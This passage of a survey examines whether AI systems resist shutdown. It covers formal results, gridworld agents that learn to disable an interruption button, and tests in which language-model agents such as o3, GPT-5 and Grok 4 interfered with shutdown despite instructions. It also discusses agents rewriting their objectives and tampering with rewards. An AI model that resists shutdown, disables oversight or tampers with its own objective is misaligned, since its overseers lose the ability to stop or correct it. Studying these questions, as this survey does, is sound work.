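*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also reaches a mixed conclusion. It argues that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may have limited predictive use, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. However, it argues that the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

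*The Veto Variable* tries to make its argument without random goals. If a goal requires the machine to operate for some time, shutting it down sooner sets the goal back by definition, so there is no need to count other possible goals. This seems right for goals of that kind, such as delivering the coffee in person. But the paper concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what the machine will do, because a robot may lose something by shutting down but lose more by resisting.

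### Rewards that training leaves open

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) asked which reward functions a machine might have after training, since these are not chosen at random. Their model is a finite Markov decision process with discounting, in which the machine visits only some states during training. They assume that training gives the machine a reward function under which the best behaviour in the visited states is also best by the developer's standard. They call such reward functions training-compatible. Training does not restrict the rewards for unvisited states.

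The machine then meets a new situation in which one action shuts it down permanently. The other actions lead to states that it never visited in training, and at least one of these is *recurrent*, which means that the machine can keep returning to it. For any training-compatible reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the recurrent state produces another training-compatible function, because the machine visited neither state in training. If later rewards count for nearly as much as early ones, shutdown is no longer the best choice under the new function.

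If a training-compatible function favours shutdown, swapping the values it gives to shutdown and to a recurrent state produces another training-compatible function that doesn't. If all such functions are equally likely, the chance that the machine shuts down is therefore at most one half, or at most one in ten if there are nine recurrent states to swap with. Krakovna and Kramár conclude that a machine that learns its goal in this way is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

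Thorstad disputes the assumption that the functions are equally likely. He imagines finding someone's pet albino snake unattended. A person could walk away, steal the snake, kill it or frighten children with it. Listing more options doesn't make walking away less likely, because the person has learned what theft is and can recognise a new case of it. Thorstad argues that today's leading AI models also learn features that many situations share, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, learning to obey some shutdown requests could carry over to others.

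The objection is convincing against the assumption of equal probabilities, but it doesn't show how a trained machine will generalise. If a cleaning robot finished every job in training and its owner never interrupted it, its training fits both "obey the owner" and "finish the rooms", and it might follow either in a new building. Thorstad accepts that developers might improve safety by including many shutdown requests in training, but he denies that the theorem establishes a danger without them.

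### What being off is worth

In the counting arguments, being off has its own reward, which the researchers swap with the other rewards. Some programs have no reward for being off and stop adding up rewards when the machine stops. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that this way of handling shutdown can determine whether a machine avoids or seeks its own end.

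Martin and colleagues study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no real computer could run, and a simpler agent that knows exactly how its environment works. At each step the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and can take no more actions. In these models, the probabilities of the possible observations may add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. For example, an agent that expects light with probability 0.5 and darkness with probability 0.4 has a 0.1 chance of dying. They prove that an agent which maximises value behaves exactly as though death were a permanent state with a reward of 0, even if nothing in the program represents death.

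Suppose such an agent can die now or live for three more steps. If each step has a reward of +1, living is worth 3 and dying is worth 0, so the agent should live. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes living worth −3 while dying is still worth 0, so the agent should die at once. More generally, the theorems show that if rewards are never negative, the agent with full knowledge avoids certain death whenever it has an alternative with positive value, and if all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death as soon as it can.

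Adding a constant to every reward usually doesn't change what an agent does. The choice reverses here because the subtraction leaves the implicit reward of 0 after death unchanged. If death were an ordinary state with a reward of 0 per step, subtracting 2 from every reward would bring the total for the same three steps to −6 in the dead state and −3 in the living one, so the agent would still choose to live.

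In an ordinary training program, a developer who means to reward speed could accidentally give a robot a reason to destroy itself. Suppose a delivery robot loses one point for every second it takes to arrive, and the trial ends if it falls down the stairs. If its destination is 60 seconds away, the robot scores at best −60 by driving there, but −5 by falling down the stairs after five seconds.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use such an agent as a tripwire that would destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous. They admit that an agent looking for ways to destroy itself would also be a safety risk.

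The paper also shows how surviving can make an agent too confident that it is safe. Suppose AIXI initially gives equal odds to a safe world and to one in which it has a 10% chance of dying at every step. After surviving ten steps, it puts the probability of the dangerous world at about 26%. After 50 steps, this falls to about 0.5%, even if the dangerous world is the real one. Only its own death could have corrected this belief, and it can't observe that. An agent that always avoids a cliff doesn't become overconfident in this way, because it never takes the risk and so can't treat its survival as evidence of safety.

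### A button the machine can reach

Elliott Thornley's theorem (2024) concerns a machine that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Thornley assumes six things about the machine:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.
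- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between prospects that it ranks equally.
- It predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them to the present one.
- It is indifferent to interfering with the button as such, and cares only about what follows.

Suppose the cleaning robot expects three clean rooms if nobody presses the button and two if somebody does, because the owner will finish part of the job by hand. If the robot leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 50%, and it can expect 2.5 clean rooms. Hiding the button cuts the chance to 10% and raises the expected number to 2.9. Pressing it makes shutdown 90% likely and lowers the expected number to 2.1, so the robot should hide the button. If the owner would clean all four rooms instead, the robot can expect 3.5 clean rooms by leaving the button alone, 3.1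 by hiding it and 3.9 by pressing it, so it should press it.

The theorem is that such a machine reliably interferes with the button, one way or the other, whenever it prefers one result to the other, however slightly. Thornley proposes training agents to be neutral about how long they run, by giving them no preference between courses of events of different lengths. As *The Veto Variable* points out, such an agent falls outside arguments that assume complete preferences. By design, it violates completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

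Thorstad accepts Thornley's proof but disputes its relevance to a machine that someone has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. The dog's preference changes when it hears the command, and Thornley's theorem describes only the situation in which no command has been given.

A request can also change a machine's predictions. Suppose the cleaning robot estimates a 1% chance that carrying on will flood the flat, which its objective scores at −100. Finishing the job without a flood is worth 3 points and being off is worth 0. Carrying on has an expected value of about 2, so the robot continues. If the owner then shouts for it to stop, the robot might raise its estimate of the chance of a flood to 20%. Carrying on would now have an expected value of −17.6, so the robot should shut down, even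 though it still doesn't care about the button itself. A machine that cares about human preferences has another reason to comply, because disobeying a request is part of what it scores. Thornley's sixth assumption would be false of that machine.

Thornley argues that it would be hard to train a machine to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that the machine needs this training only if it would otherwise be willing to cause a catastrophe after people have begged it not to, and that Thornley hasn't argued that it would be.

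The strength of Thorstad's argument from evidence depends on why the owner wants to stop the machine. The owner's shout is useful evidence to a robot whose objective takes floods into account. If the designer left floods out, the robot can become certain that the flat is about to flood and still have no reason to stop. The argument is therefore weakest when the objective is wrong, which is when people are particularly likely to need the button. Thorstad's argument from respect for human preferences still applies, provided the designer's mistake left that respect intact.

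### The off-switch game

A machine could also be uncertain about its objective, and so treat a person's decision as evidence about the right objective. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this with a model called the off-switch game. In the game, a robot considers an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the robot off.

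Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switching off is worth 0. If the person always knows whether the action is good, deferring lets good actions go ahead and stops bad ones. That is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot should leave the off switch working and let the person use it. This holds even without a reward for obedience, because the person has information the robot lacks.

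People make mistakes, so suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e, and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e

Deferring is worth more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. At e = 0.1, it is worth 5. At e = 0.5, it is worth 1, and the robot should act without asking.

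If the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10(p − e), where e is the chance that the person errs. Deferring is better than acting when e is less than 1 − p, the chance that the action is bad, and better than switching off when e is less than p. The robot should therefore defer only to a person who errs less often than the robot would by following its own best guess.

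| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring, if the person errs 10% of the time | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | Defer |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | Defer |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | Act or defer |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | Act |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | Act |

As the robot becomes more confident, its reason to defer shrinks, and can disappear before the robot reaches certainty. This is reasonable if the confidence is justified. But if the action is good only 60% of the time and the robot puts the chance at 95%, it acts and gets an average of 2 instead of the 5 it would get by deferring. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on how accurately the robot estimates its own chance of error. *The Veto Variable* similarly argues that machines have reason to escape human control if they treat their objective as settled, and accepts that properly calibrated uncertainty, together with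 sufficiently rational people, reverses the incentive.

The game also gives the robot no way to influence the person. A robot that could choose how to describe its proposal might raise the chance of approval without making the action better. Whether it would have reason to do so depends on its objective. If it is trying to find out what the person wants, misleading them would make their decision less reliable evidence.

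### When a machine protects its objective

The off-switch game does not cover what a machine would do if someone tried to change its objective. Omohundro argued that a machine would normally preserve its objective, for the same reason that the cleaning robot had to avoid an update that would change its objective to quietness. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined when this argument holds. They consider agents that can rewrite their own objective or policy at any moment, and distinguish three kinds by how they evaluate a rewrite.

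A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by whatever objective it will have then. An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present objective, but assumes it will keep following its present policy however it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its present objective, but predicts how modifying itself would change its later actions.

Suppose the cleaning robot normally cleans three rooms a night and earns three points. It discovers a command that would rewrite its objective to award four points every night regardless of what it does. After the rewrite it would have no reason to clean, so assume it would leave every room dirty.

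| Kind of robot | Value of keeping the objective | Value of rewriting it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 3 | 4 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 3 | 3 | Either |
| Realistic | 3 | 0 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues give a similar example with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and can use it to replace its objective with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic program would use the bug and then only have to make sure that nobody changed the objective back. A realistic one would predict that it would win fewer games after the change, so it would leave the objective alone. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem for realistic agents doesn't rule out the program tampering with the chessboard software to receive the reward for winning without having won.

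Omohundro's conclusion therefore holds for an agent that can predict the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its present objective. The ignorant agent might damage its own program by accident, however well it plans in other respects. The hedonistic agent could turn into what Everitt and colleagues call a survival agent, which cares only about staying on to enjoy its easy points. If being off scores 0, the rewritten cleaning robot loses four points for every night it is off. But Everitt and colleagues also describe a milder possibility, in which the agent no longer cares whether anyone shuts it down.

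A realistic agent performs best as measured by its original objective, which is a problem if that objective is wrong, because the agent would resist a designer's attempt to correct it. If its designers wanted its objective to improve as it learned more about what people value, the agent might rewrite itself to stop learning. It might also remove any part of its program that makes it try unfamiliar actions, because exploring usually lowers the score it expects.

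Rhys Southan and colleagues object that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and doesn't do what is necessary to achieve it. Once the agent gives up that goal, failing to pursue it is no longer irrational in this sense. On this view, a chess program that gave up chess as a goal would not be instrumentally irrational.

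The objection works against the idea that rationality alone commits every agent to its present goals. It has less force against the realistic agent, which scores the rewrite before making it, while it still has the old objective, and takes the option with the higher score. The calculation is the same whether or not rationality requires keeping the objective. The relevant question for a real machine is whether it evaluates changes to itself in this way.

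## Experiments on small learning agents

The agents in the formal arguments mostly have the best policy from the start, but a learning agent has to develop one from the rewards it receives, and it can develop a habit of avoiding shutdown in the process. Researchers have studied this mainly in small grid worlds, where they can work out the best policy by hand and compare it with what the agent learned.

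### A robot that learns to stay indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside, the more important job, for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward for that trip. If a trip takes as long as a round of sorting, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

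This robot avoids the place where people switch it off because trips there have earned little reward, not because anyone rewarded it for staying on. If it could also reach a switch that disabled its remote control, trips would again earn a reward of 1, and it could learn to use that switch too. This can happen even if the designer made no mistake in the rewards. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct and ask how to stop the interruptions from distorting what the robot learns.

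### Why the update rule matters

Many learning agents keep a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s. In a method called Q-learning, the agent corrects the entry after each step by the rule

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far the entry moves. The maximum means that the agent values s′ as though it will take the best action there, whatever it really does next. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes:

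Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)]

Suppose the cleaning robot drives from the hall to the kitchen, where its table lists cleaning at 10 and standing still at 2. The entry for driving to the kitchen is 9, the drive earns no reward, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. As the robot arrives, its owner presses a button that makes it stand still. Under Q-learning, the new entry is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the entry doesn't change. Under Sarsa, it is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 5.4. If driving to the bedroom has an entry of 7, the Sarsa robot now prefers the bedroom.

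Sarsa is an *on-policy* method, so it learns the value of the behaviour the agent actually follows, including interruptions. Q-learning is *off-policy* and can learn the value of the best behaviour while the agent follows a different one.

This difference protects the Q-learning robot only if the interruption takes a particular form. In the warehouse, rain and shutdown are events in the world, so even a Q-learning robot would discover that trips outside pay badly. Orseau and Armstrong therefore make an interruption override the agent's action, as the owner's button does. The robot's record then shows it standing still in the kitchen as if it had chosen to, and the low reward counts against standing still, not against the kitchen. They write the overridden policy as

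INT(π)(a | s) = θ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

where π is the agent's own policy, π_INT is the behaviour that the interruption imposes, I(s) is the chance that a situation calls for one, and θ limits how often the agent gives way. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, π ends up as good as the best policy for a world with no interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents, explains the aim as learning how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

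Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa lacks it. Their counterexample to Sarsa has two states and a γ of 0.5. The agent can stay in the first state and earn 0.9 points a step, or take a course through the second state that earns 1 point a step but exposes it to interruptions, which earn 0. Without interruptions, the exposed course is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the agent gives way to interruptions at least half the time, the exposed course is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay. Sarsa gains the property with a small change, which is to update its table after an interruption using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action it had to take.

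The proofs require θ, the probability that the agent obeys an interruption, to start below 1 and approach it slowly, because an agent that always obeyed might never learn what lies beyond the point where people stop it. One schedule in the paper is θ = 1 − c/log t after t steps, with c no greater than 1. At c = 1, a robot would still ignore about 7% of button presses after a million steps. A smaller c lowers that figure but gives the robot fewer chances to explore. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

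Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic world a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown. It is a fair one, but the agent tolerates interruptions because of how it learns, and ignoring interruptions isn't the same as cooperating with them. If the owner switches the robot off at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should ideally finish its room beforehand and leave nothing half-done in the hallway. They suspect that this needs a different solution.

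### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of whether an agent will avoid being interrupted. The agent moves one cell at a time across a small grid to a goal on the far side of a narrow corridor. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent, which then stays there until the episode ends at step 100. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. The agent loses a point per step and gains 50 at the goal.

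The agent learns from this visible reward. The researchers grade the agent by a hidden score, which equals the visible reward in episodes without an interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the gridworld, reports that the two routes are 8 and 12 steps long. What the agent earns on each route can be calculated from these lengths.

| Route | Steps | Average visible reward | Hidden score |
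|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the corridor | 8 | (42 − 100)/2 = −29 | 42 |
| By way of the button | 12 | 38 | 38 |

An agent that maximises visible reward should press the button, and one that does what the designers want should leave it alone.

Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, entered the corridor and risked being interrupted, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. This result required a small change to Rainbow's code. When an interruption replaced the agent's move "left" with "up", the program had to record "up". If it had recorded "left", Rainbow would have learned that moving left from that cell often fails.

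A2C has no world model and no search procedure, so its button-pressing is good evidence that training alone can produce shutdown resistance. In the formal arguments, resistance follows from an agent's objective. Both agents here had the same reward in the same grid, and it favoured the button by 67 points, yet only A2C pressed it. Rainbow is the safer of the two because its update rule makes it wrongly value the corridor as though nobody would ever interrupt the agent.

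The experiment is small, and the researchers discarded the worst quarter of their 20 training runs for each agent to reduce noise. They also call the hidden score an imperfect stand-in for safe interruptibility, since it could fail if an agent knew in advance whether it would be interrupted. Despite these limits, the grid is still in use. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language-model agents in the same set of environments.

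### Rewarding a machine for staying near its set points

For the gridworld agents, staying on was useful only for reaching the goal. A designer can also put something close to self-preservation into the reward itself. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, did so to explain how animals learn. An animal has to keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near a set point, much as Ashby's homeostat had to keep its magnets near the centre. Keramati and Gutkin define the animal's *drive* as its distance from all its set points together:

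D(H) = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

Here H is the internal state, hᵢ is the present value of quantity i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are constants that shape the distance. If an action changes the internal state by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose a robot has set points of 80% charge and 30°C, and is now at 40% and 60°C. With n and m both equal to 2, its drive is √(40² + 30²) = 50. Docking brings the charge up to 80% but warms the robot to 70°C, which reduces the drive to 40, so the robot earns 10 points. If it had been at both set points, the same ten degrees of warming would have raised its drive from 0 to 10, and it would have lost 10 points. A robot that gets points for every connection to its charger would have gained points in both cases.

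Keramati and Gutkin choose n larger than m, with both above 1, so that the same meal is worth more to a hungrier animal. With n = 4, m = 2 and a single quantity, narrowing a gap from 40 to 30 earns 700 points, and narrowing one from 20 to 10 earns 300.

These rewards work only if the agent discounts the future. Suppose a robot with a drive of 10 lets the drive climb to 50 before bringing it down to 0. It earns −40 and then +50, a total of 10, the same as it would earn by going straight to 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the detour is worth −40 + 45 = 5, while the direct route is worth 10. Keramati and Gutkin prove that for any γ below 1, the policy that collects the most discounted reward also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations.

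An agent of this kind can learn to act before a reading leaves its range, while a protective loop acts only afterward. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an earlier experiment in which animals received a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop faded because the animals began to warm themselves in response to the cue. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agents learned the same response from the reward formula alone.

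Later work has implemented this approach with neural networks. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to eating habits, with an agent whose environment includes the processes inside its own body.

This objective doesn't guarantee that a machine will try to stay on. Suppose a robot is exactly at its set points and expects to drift 10 away, then recover one step later. At γ = 0.9, that future is worth −10 + 9 = −1. If being off counts as 0, as in the models of Martin and colleagues, this robot should prefer to be off. The robot with a drive of 50 and a dock within reach can still earn reward, so it should stay on. Keramati and Gutkin were modelling animals, which have no off switch, so an engineer who used their formula to make a robot protect itself would have to choose a value for being off.

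### Agents that don't mind how long they run

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, tests his proposal for length-neutral training on agents that collect coins in grids of up to five by five cells. In one grid, the agent shuts down after two steps, which is long enough to reach a coin worth 2. Stepping on a button delays the shutdown by one step, which lets the agent reach a coin worth 4.

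They measure two things. *Neutrality* is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the length of the run:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l)

With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent picks each half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose:

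Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) · E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l)

C is the value of the coins, with later coins discounted. Ignoring that discount, three policies in the example grid compare as follows.

| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coin value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never press, take the 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Press half the time, take the best coin in reach | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Always press, take the 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

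To train for the policy in the middle row, the researchers run the agent through the same grid 32 times and pay

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

for a coin of value c. In this formula, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so a long run doesn't pay more just for being long. The number of available lengths is k, i is the number of the present run, and a counts how often the agent has already chosen this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent on its fifth run that has picked the long one four times gets 0.9² = 0.81 of the normal reward for picking it again, and 1.23 times the normal reward for switching. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't simply alternate, and the best it can do is choose at random.

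On 200 grids that the agents had not met in training, the results were:

| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO, length-neutral reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0 |
| A2C, length-neutral reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

PPO, like A2C, is an on-policy method. In a single grid, a neutrality of about 0.75 corresponds to picking one length 79% of the time, which is further from an even split than it sounds. The gain in usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids but worse on new ones, and the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept their own agents from memorising the training set.

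Thorstad objects that these agents give up the benefits of running longer. He compares them to a person who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail for evasion, and who forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail. All three policies in the table score 1 for usefulness, although the last collects twice as much as the first. If the coin beyond the button were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 and an ordinary one would get 100, and the gap can grow without limit.

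Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected value of the coins would better match what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. But they write that an agent could score well on that measure only by reliably choosing the longer run, and that such an agent is liable to resist shutdown, so the loss is deliberate. They argue that in a less predictable world their agent would not make every choice at random. It would behave like someone who is certain that nothing they do affects when they will die, and who gets on with their work. They had not yet tested whether such an agent is useful in the ordinary sense.

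Even with that defence, a neutral cleaning robot would not give up cleaning time to reach its dock if its training treats a flat battery as the end of a run. The developer would have to distinguish the endings the robot should ignore from the ones it should avoid.

The team also trained small language models in this way. In a later version of the work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, they gave two models a choice between leaving the time of shutdown alone and paying to delay it. Paying raised the expected score but lowered the score for a run of any given length. Training cut the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B. This shows generalisation, because the training problems involved no uncertainty about when shutdown would come, but the remaining chance of interference is fairly high. Training also went too far with the Llama model,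 which became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so was better for a run of every length.

### Plans inside trained networks

None of the gridworld agents was given a search procedure, but they might still look ahead. Studies of two game-playing networks suggest that training can build something like a search into the network itself.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examined the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero without its usual tree search. The researchers replaced the network's internal activity on one square of the board with activity from a slightly altered position, and measured how much this harmed its choice of move. In certain positions, the harm was unusually large when they replaced activity on the square where the player's following move would land. They also trained a *probe*, a simple program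 that reads a network's internal activity, to predict the best move two turns ahead. It was right 92% of the time in positions where the network found a single best line.

A probe can pick up information that a network carries but doesn't use, so experiments that alter the network's activity are more convincing. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used both methods on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Their probes could predict from the agent's activity which way it would later step or push a box on particular squares. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different route, they could steer the agent along it, even where the new route was worse. These plans emerged during training at about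 the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computing time before it moved.

The boundary between a trained habit and a search is therefore less sharp than the example of the cleaning robots suggested. If its dock were unplugged, a robot with a trained network might work out a route to another one. But neither game contains an off switch, so evidence that a network plans moves for a rook or a box doesn't show whether it would plan to keep itself running. Evidence of planning also doesn't establish how goal-directed the network is, which researchers measure in other ways.

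### From small grids to larger systems

The A2C agent had a million steps to come across the button and learn what it did. A large system may rarely or never face a real shutdown during training, so its behaviour would depend on what it carries over from other situations. Thorstad disagrees with Krakovna and Kramár about what would carry over, and an experiment in which an agent trains and acts in a single grid can't settle that disagreement. Cullen and colleagues come closer by testing on new grids, but those grids still contain the same kinds of coins, walls and buttons.

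The reassuring result about Q-learning may not transfer either. Its proof requires a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other and never stops trying every action, so no mistake is permanent. Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned their language models with a *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the policy directly towards actions that earned more reward. Leike and colleagues consider such methods, like Sarsa, unsafe without modification, and Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether all of them could easily be fixed. This matters only if interruptions during training reduce the model's reward, which a developer can check.

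Length-neutral training relies on repeating one situation many times with an agent that can't remember earlier attempts. An agent with a memory could satisfy the reward by alternating between short and long runs, with no randomness. Cullen and colleagues plan to move to agents that operate computers and websites, where it will also be harder to calculate the most an agent could have achieved in a given time. They could calculate this exactly in a five-by-five grid, but they need only a rough estimate.

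## Experiments on language-model agents facing shutdown

Unlike the agents in the gridworlds, a language-model agent can read that someone is about to switch it off. It is built on a language model, a neural network that learns to continue text from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and complete tasks, and a program around it lets it run commands, read the results and continue. Such an agent's response to shutdown is hard to explain because its training included both rewards for finishing tasks and a great deal of writing about death.

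### Four explanations and what they predict

Suppose an office agent has sorted half a pile of invoices when it gets a message that its computer is about to shut down, and the agent blocks the shutdown. It may have done so only because its instructions were unclear. If the user asked it to sort every invoice and also to accept a shutdown, it had to guess which request took priority.

The agent may also tend to finish what it starts. Chin reports that Palisade Research, an independent group that has run many of these tests, has suggested this tendency could come from training on maths and programming problems. This training mainly rewards the correct final answer, which may encourage a model to work around obstacles.

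Another possibility is that the model is imitating human writing. People write about wanting to live, and novelists write about computers that fight anyone who tries to switch them off. A model that continues such text could act the same way. Or the model may have a standing preference for continuing to run, which affects its behaviour whatever its task.

| Explanation | Resistance should be common when | Resistance should stop when |
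|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Two instructions conflict and neither ranks first | The prompt says which comes first |
| Push to finish the task | The prompt stresses the goal | The task is done |
| Imitation of human talk about survival | The situation resembles a story about a threatened person or machine | Developers change what the model learns from such stories |
| Standing preference for running | Shutdown is permanent | Something the model ranks higher outweighs it |

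More than one of these explanations can be true. Imitation concerns where the behaviour comes from, and a model could acquire a standing preference from human writing as well as from other training. A weak standing preference is especially hard to rule out, because a clear instruction might outweigh it in every test.

### Palisade's maths problems

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's main experiment, which covered thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Palisade published its first results in 2025, and the rates below are for models of that time.

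In each trial, the model had to solve a series of maths problems, which it requested one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would trigger a shutdown. The model could make the request and leave the rest unsolved, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on. A trial counted as resistance if the model answered later problems.

Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. When the user's prompt told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when Palisade specified that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2% when Palisade added that this instruction took priority over all others.

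Secondary accounts disagree about how often Grok 4 interfered with shutdown under the strongest wording of the instruction not to. Chin writes that it still interfered in most trials, which conflicts with Thorstad's figure. The two accounts may describe different placements of the instruction. Thorstad's figures appear to be for the *user prompt*, which carries the user's request, rather than the *system prompt*, in which a developer sets the rules for a whole session. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. Some models interfered up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

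The researchers were surprised that the instruction had less effect in the system prompt. Developers generally intend the system prompt to outrank the user's request, so putting the instruction there should have made the priorities clearer. The result is evidence that unclear instructions don't fully explain the models' behavior, unless the models had not learned that ranking.

One sentence from the user almost eliminated resistance in o3 and GPT-5, which is hard to reconcile with a strong, persistent preference to keep running. Grok 4's 67% resistance rate is harder to explain as confusion, because the prompt had already addressed unfinished work. A drive to finish the task fits that rate better.

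Chin also reports that models resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again. Imitation and a standing preference both predict this. So does a push to finish the task, because a model could solve the remaining problems after a restart but not after a permanent shutdown. In December 2025, Palisade repeated the test with a robot and again found some resistance, which instructions reduced but did not eliminate.

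Thorstad urges caution about generalizing from these results because the task was harmless, Palisade studied only one kind of task, and the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came largely from one of the thirteen models. He suggests that the results for the other twelve could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is fair for the trials with clear instructions, but three models resisted at very high rates without them.

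### Google DeepMind's clearer instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built a similar test in 2025 and changed the instructions one step at a time. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Prompt says a shutdown may come and to allow it | 84% |
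| Prompt also says that shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same, but the model learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request after the task is finished | 100% |

Their measure was stricter than Palisade's, counting anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure. The 93% failure rate in the first condition therefore includes runs in which the model only tried to hand in its answers early, and should not be read as a rate of sabotage.

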